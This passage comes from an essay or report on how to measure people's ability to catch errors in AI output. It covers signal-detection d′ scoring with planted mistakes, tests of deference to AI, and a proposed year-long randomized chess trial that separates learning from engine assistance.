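A test of how well people work without AI doesn't measure how well they check an AI's work. A good programmer may catch errors in her own code but accept a plausible mistake from an assistant she trusts. Someone who couldn't have written the program may find the mistake by running it. Gan and Gan cite research showing that even experts follow incorrect automated advice, and that training and instructions have not prevented this.

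Trattner's proposed protocol for testing retained verification skill is a good starting point. It compares four groups: one sees the AI's verdict first, another sees the evidence and judges the claim before seeing the verdict, a third practises without AI, and a fourth does something unrelated. Everyone then judges new claims without AI 7 to 14 days later, and again after a longer interval if the tool is meant for regular professional use.

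The later test measures how well people judge claims without AI. It does not measure whether they notice when an AI is wrong, which requires showing them some wrong answers. Trattner recommends varying whether the AI's advice is correct, and Gan and Gan describe how to score the results. They would plant known errors in work that is otherwise sound and count two things: the hit rate, which is the share of errors a person catches, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound work she wrongly rejects. Her ability to tell them apart is

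d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. (This d′ is different from the effect size d.) Suppose that one reviewer catches 90% of errors but also rejects 40% of sound work, while another catches 70% and rejects 10%. Their scores are 1.53 and 1.81, so the second is better at telling good work from bad, although she catches fewer errors. Counting only the errors caught would favour someone who rejects everything.

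The same score can also show whether people defer too much. If a person and an AI notice different things and she uses both sources well, the square of her score with the AI should equal the sum of the squares of their separate scores. A reviewer with a d′ of 1.645 catches half of all errors at a 5% false-alarm rate. With an AI whose d′ is 2.5, she should reach √(1.645² + 2.5²) = 2.99 and catch 91% at the same false-alarm rate. If she does much worse, she is either deferring to the AI or missing the same errors it misses. Reliable scores need long tests. Even with 100 flawed and 100 sound items, the standard error for this reviewer working alone is about 0.25, so one such test could not reliably separate the two reviewers above.

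### A trial that would separate learning from borrowing

Chess would suit such a trial because its engines are superhuman and free, and researchers can keep one version for as long as they like. The trial would last a year and randomly assign 1,800 club players to six groups of 300:

| Group | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Engine shows the best move on request | Practice without an engine |
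| 2 | Engine shows the best move on request | The same |
| 3 | Engine gives feedback after each attempt | Practice without an engine |
| 4 | Engine gives feedback after each attempt | The same |
| 5 | Practice without an engine | The same |
| 6 | No assigned practice | The same |

Groups 1 to 5 would practise for three hours a week on the same kinds of position, and the software would record how many positions each player completed. Everyone would take supervised tests and be paid for correct answers. The tests would take place before the trial, the day after groups 1 and 3 lost access to the engine, a month later, and at the end of the year.

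In each test, players would first solve new positions without help, some of kinds they had practised and some of other kinds. They would then review an engine's recommended moves, some of which the researchers had replaced with mistakes, and say which they would reject. The researchers would also track tournament results against players outside the trial, because players who make moves an engine scores higher don't always win more games.

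The earlier formula gives about 390 players per group to detect d = 0.2. If scores before the trial correlate at 0.7 with later scores, adjusting for them cuts this to about 200. Recruiting 300 per group allows for a third to drop out.

If players only borrow the engine's strength, groups 1 and 3 should do little better without it than group 6, which had no assigned practice. If players learn as much from the engine as from ordinary practice, groups 1 and 3 should match group 5 at the end of the year, and if they learn more, they should beat group 5. Comparing groups 3 and 4 would test whether players' unaided skill depends on continuing to study with an engine, a question the Go records leave open.

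The hardest part would be keeping the players in group 5 away from free engines for a year. Shen and Tamkin struggled to keep their control group from using AI even for a single session. A newly invented game would solve this, because no engine for it would exist outside the trial. But every player would be a beginner, so the trial could test how people acquire skill but not whether experts lose it.
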